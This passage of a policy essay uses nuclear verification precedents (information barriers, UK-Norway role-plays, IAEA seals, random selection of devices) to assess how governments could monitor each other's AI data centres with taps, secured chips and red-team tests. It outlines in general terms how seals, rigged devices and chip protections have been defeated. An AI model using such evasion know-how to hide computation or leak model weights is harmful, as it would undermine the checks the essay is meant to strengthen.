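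The host would certify the system before using it near a weapon part, and the IAEA would have to authenticate it. The IAEA could test the system on unclassified plutonium of known mass and composition and see whether the right light came on. This test would reveal a fault but may miss tampering, because the host could have hidden a switch in the electronics that lets the system measure correctly during the test and show green for an empty box afterwards. Once the system had measured a real weapon part, the host would also be reluctant to let inspectors open it, because its memory might hold secrets.

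In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian experts an information barrier, using a real weapon component. A Russian laboratory at Sarov later built its own system with American support and demonstrated it in 2009. Each country had seen the other's technology work, but neither had to rely on it for a treaty.

The initiative ended in 2002, before the IAEA had monitored any classified weapon parts under it. Shea, who has written several histories of the project, reports substantial progress on the approaches for the first facilities. Then elections brought new leaders to both countries, and their governments decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The experts had also drafted a model agreement between the IAEA and a nuclear-armed state. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think it could still serve as a basis for real agreements. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*,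 argues that designers of future disarmament checks can build on this work. But they would have little evidence about whether the two governments would have accepted the equipment in daily use.

### Britain and Norway swap roles

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. The design goals in the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) were that it be robust, simple and relatively inexpensive. Since engineers from both countries took part from the start, neither side had to work out afterwards what an unfamiliar component was for. Norway has no nuclear weapons and may not acquire knowledge that would help it build them, so the barrier had to work even if inspectors were not allowed to see the measurements.

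Britain and Norway also tested procedures in role-playing exercises. Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed country that was dismantling a weapon, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The exercises took place in Norway in 2008 and 2009, and a radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the warhead (UK government, 2012).

In 2010 Britain and Norway swapped roles, and British officials had to protect a site from Norwegian inspectors. According to a UK government (2012) presentation, the two sides spent the first day negotiating over access and equipment. They agreed that the host, to protect its secrets, would supply and operate the measuring equipment. In return, the inspectors got random selection and a confirmatory inspection. The two sides also tested seals during the exercise.

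This is the opposite of Votkinsk, where the inspecting side supplied the machine. The people involved accepted both arrangements, so ownership seems to matter less than what the other side gets in exchange. But Britain and Norway are allies, and a Norwegian who failed to notice a deception in the exercise put nobody in danger. The two countries later studied trust as a subject in itself. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists "confidence in verification processes" as one of three main areas of work, alongside access to sites and information barriers.

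### How the IAEA checks shared equipment

The IAEA routinely relies on equipment it does not fully control. In some plants it uses shared cameras or takes readings from the operator's own instruments, because a second set would be expensive or get in the way. It then has to show that its conclusions are still independent.

Modern IAEA cameras sign each picture with a cryptographic key inside a tamper-indicating housing, so inspectors can tell if someone replaces a picture or opens the camera. If the agency uses an operator's scales, its inspectors can test them with their own weights. The agency can also take a sensor's signal through a sealed junction box before the signal reaches the operator's computer. These precautions protect the agency against false readings. The host protects itself by examining equipment before it enters the plant and by restricting where inspectors may install it.

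Many states accept IAEA monitoring equipment, usually for years at a time. This monitoring is easier than monitoring a rival's AI company, because an IAEA camera typically records containers and doors, and a spy would learn little from a picture of a container.

### One copy to use and one to take apart

Random selection allows a verifier to use a device that the host built. In its simplest form it works like this:

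1. The two sides agree on a design and publish it, at least to each other.
2. The host builds ten identical copies.
3. The verifier picks one at random for use and another to take home.
4. Its engineers dismantle the second copy and compare it with the design.
5. The host installs the first copy while the verifier watches, and the verifier seals it.

If the verifier supplies the devices, the host does the picking and dismantling.

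The host doesn't know which copy will go where, so it risks discovery if it rigs any of them. If it rigs five of the ten, there is a 50 per cent chance that the verifier dismantles a rigged copy and discovers the fraud. The chance that a rigged copy goes into use while a clean one goes to the laboratory is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. Those odds are poor for a government that wants to keep its cheating secret, but they give the verifier little reassurance. If the host rigs only one copy, it has a one in ten chance of getting that copy into use, with no risk of discovery if it does.

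AI monitoring could need thousands of identical devices, which helps when checking them by dismantling a random sample. If someone has rigged 1 per cent of 10,000 network taps, dismantling 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one rigged tap. If only one of the 10,000 is rigged, the chance is 3 per cent. Random selection therefore protects a verifier against widespread false readings better than it protects a host against one well-placed spying device. The host needs a second defence against that device, such as control over everything the tap sends out.

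The method also fails if the design itself has a hidden weakness, because every copy will share the weakness and still match the design. Joint design is meant to prevent this, and it works best when the device is simple enough for both teams to understand completely. An extreme example is the radiation-measuring system that Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built around the 6502, a processor from 1975. Its makers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later, and it has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

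After installation, the verifier relies on seals. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap with random scratches on the inside. The agency photographs the scratches before use and checks them against the photographs when the seal comes back. These seals don't stop anyone from opening a box, and a skilled attacker may replace one unnoticed. A Los Alamos team reported in the 1990s that it could defeat all 94 types of seal it studied, using quick and cheap methods.

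### What carries over to data centres

Much of this could work in a data centre. The sealed room where computers compare hashes with plaintext is a kind of information barrier, since only a verdict comes out. Engineers can also take a network tap apart more easily than a detector that has been near a warhead. Hashing also lets the host check every message the tap sends, which was not possible with the X-ray machine.

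However, a tap on AI servers has to handle far more data than an information barrier for plutonium, which only has to produce a red or green light once per container. Baker and colleagues put the traffic between AI servers at around 100 gigabytes a second for each tap, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Traffic between chips inside a server is about ten times as heavy. A tap therefore has to pick random samples or process the data on the spot, and either requires much faster electronics than Kütt and Glaser's processor from 1975.

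The data are also valuable in themselves, because a rival who copies a model's weights has the model. A rival who learned the exact mass of plutonium in a warhead would still have to build the warhead. The two sides at Votkinsk could settle for a scanner that revealed slightly too much about one missile, but an AI company could lose its main product through a single leak.

### Chips that report on themselves

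The prover's own AI chips could do the monitoring, if they had trustworthy security features. The two important ones are secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and the protected area used for confidential computing. A chip with both could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest possible view of what a chip did, because nobody would have to infer it from outside.

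But the prover would own and operate this hardware, and the verifier might not trust its designer or its factory. The alternative is to leave the AI chips unchanged and attach separate devices supplied by the verifier.

| | Security features in the prover's chips | Separate devices from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What they can observe | The code and data inside the chip | Traffic, power draw and other outward signs |
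| Whose suppliers the verifier depends on | The prover's, which may be hostile | Its own, and it can use several |
| Main worry of the host | A hidden way for the chip's designer to get in | A foreign device that spies or sabotages |
| What happens if someone finds a flaw | The owner may have to replace the AI chip | The verifier can replace a much cheaper device |
| Main technical weakness | Chip makers put speed before security | Measurements from outside are less precise |

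The record of chip security does not favour the first column. Baker and colleagues call it mixed at best, and point to researchers with small budgets who have got past the protections of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related features, across its own products and AMD's. The iPhone is a better example. Enthusiasts used to break the protections of new models regularly, but the publicly known methods no longer work on phones with current software.

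AI chips have had less scrutiny than phones. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. In early 2025, Nvidia had no programme to reward outsiders who found flaws. Its chips also lacked a separate area for security functions, which the experts recommended because a small, isolated component is easier to protect.

In 2025, several academic teams inserted cheap home-made devices between processors and their memory and extracted secrets that Intel's and AMD's confidential computing was supposed to protect. One team showed that stolen keys could also undermine the proof that a job is running on a protected Nvidia chip. The manufacturers replied that their products were not designed to withstand such physical attacks. That limit may be reasonable for a bank that rents computers from Amazon, but a government that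 hosts its own AI chips has unrestricted physical access to them.

A chip's first start-up instructions are often in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, so a mistake there stays until the owner replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### What it would take to check a chip

Baker and colleagues set out four steps for making hardware from an untrusted designer acceptable. The designer discloses the relevant parts of the design, the verifier confirms that the real chip matches the design, specialists search it for weaknesses, and someone fixes what they find.

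In the second step, engineers remove the layers of a sample chip one by one and photograph each under an electron microscope. They must then work out whether the layout matches the circuit the designer described. This is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a verifier could save time by working on many copies at once and stopping at a different layer in each. The verifier might also examine only the part that handles security. Even then, the sabotage that Cankaya describes, a change in the impurities in the silicon, might not show up under the microscope.

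Software is somewhat easier to trust, because a verifier would not need most of the code in an operating system like Linux. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers found more than 1,000 security flaws in it within a few years. Programs that only keep different users of a machine apart can have just tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a program would be suitable even for verification after extensive checks.

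The verifier has less reason to doubt its own devices, because it can buy them from several suppliers it trusts and compare the results. But to repeat part of a training run, it may want the same type of chip that the prover used, and a chip with a hidden trap could repeat the false result. To avoid this, the verifier could convert the code to run on different hardware or emulate the prover's chip in software. Emulation is roughly 10,000 times slower, so it is practical only for very small samples.

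The host is harder to reassure if its chips need regular permits to run and a foreign government can withhold them. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a small, known set of the prover's own chips issues the permits, while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would learn of every permit but be unable to refuse one. This removes the threat of a foreign shutdown but leaves enforcement to politics.

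### Whether complex electronics can be trusted at all

Sceptics doubt that any amount of inspection will make two rivals trust the same advanced chip. Cankaya quotes a review from nuclear arms control that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Inspectors can find a vulnerability, but finding none proves little. In a 2026 draft, Cankaya treats every processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it in its own country. Cankaya also assumes that commercial suppliers will not resist pressure from foreign governments or their own.

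Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about devices that both sides have vetted. They want all parties to use one design that is as simple as possible, open to inspection and perhaps jointly developed, with random tear-downs and supervision of the factory. They admit this would be challenging. The disagreement is partly about time, since an open chip with a supervised supply chain might be achievable with years of work, but Cankaya wants something that governments could install within weeks or months of deciding to.

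He answers the sceptics with the design that uses duplicate computers and simple optical parts, so that the two sides do not have to trust each other. The design deals well with hidden traps, but each side still needs a computer that it can trust. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain of even one kind of signal processor takes national security agencies years and expensive infrastructure. The verifier's computer also sits in the prover's country, where the prover has more opportunities to tamper with it. The design therefore replaces much of the need to trust chips with a need to trust locks, cameras and guards.

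Relying on guarded rooms rather than certified chips seems a good exchange, because governments have long experience of guarding rooms against each other and nobody has shown how to certify a chip with billions of transistors to a rival's satisfaction. But that experience comes from a limited number of weapons plants, and AI monitoring might need guarded equipment at every large data centre.

### Letting both sides attack it

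Both sides would have to attack a complete installation, with real taps, cables, guards and a sealed room, and find out what gets through, because further argument about designs is unlikely to settle the question. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes and pilots, followed by attacks from the best available teams, such as intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition, and only then mass production.

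A convincing test would need two hostile teams, one to test each side's fear. An American team could play the host and try to hide a training run from the equipment, while a Chinese team played the verifier and tried to smuggle out a file the organisers had planted. The teams would then swap roles, as Britain and Norway did. The organisers could measure how much computation the host hid and how many bits the verifier got out, and compare both with limits set beforehand. The model on the machines could be an old one that nobody minds losing.

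The teams should also have copies of the equipment to practise on at home. Cankaya points out that a real attacker could rehearse in secret on a replica and strike only after finding a reliable method, so one short visit would be too easy a test. The teams would need to attack the equipment again after any repair, since repairs can introduce new flaws.

If a Chinese or American government team found a perfect way to deceive the taps in such a test, its government might prefer to keep the method secret for later use. Independent researchers have less reason to stay silent, particularly if they are well paid for reporting flaws. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for critical hardware flaws, much less than a secret way into a rival's data centres would be worth. Publishing the designs would also help to attract independent researchers. An expert told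 Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does about 90 per cent of its test attacks on open-source systems, because these are easier to study and their makers are more willing to fix them.

The kind of flaws found would matter as much as the number. If the attackers mostly found bad cables, careless guards and faulty software, engineers could correct these problems and test again. If the attackers kept finding ways to corrupt both sides' computers at once, the sceptics' objection would apply to the duplicate design too, and negotiators would have to fall back on rules that can be checked with cameras and chip counts.
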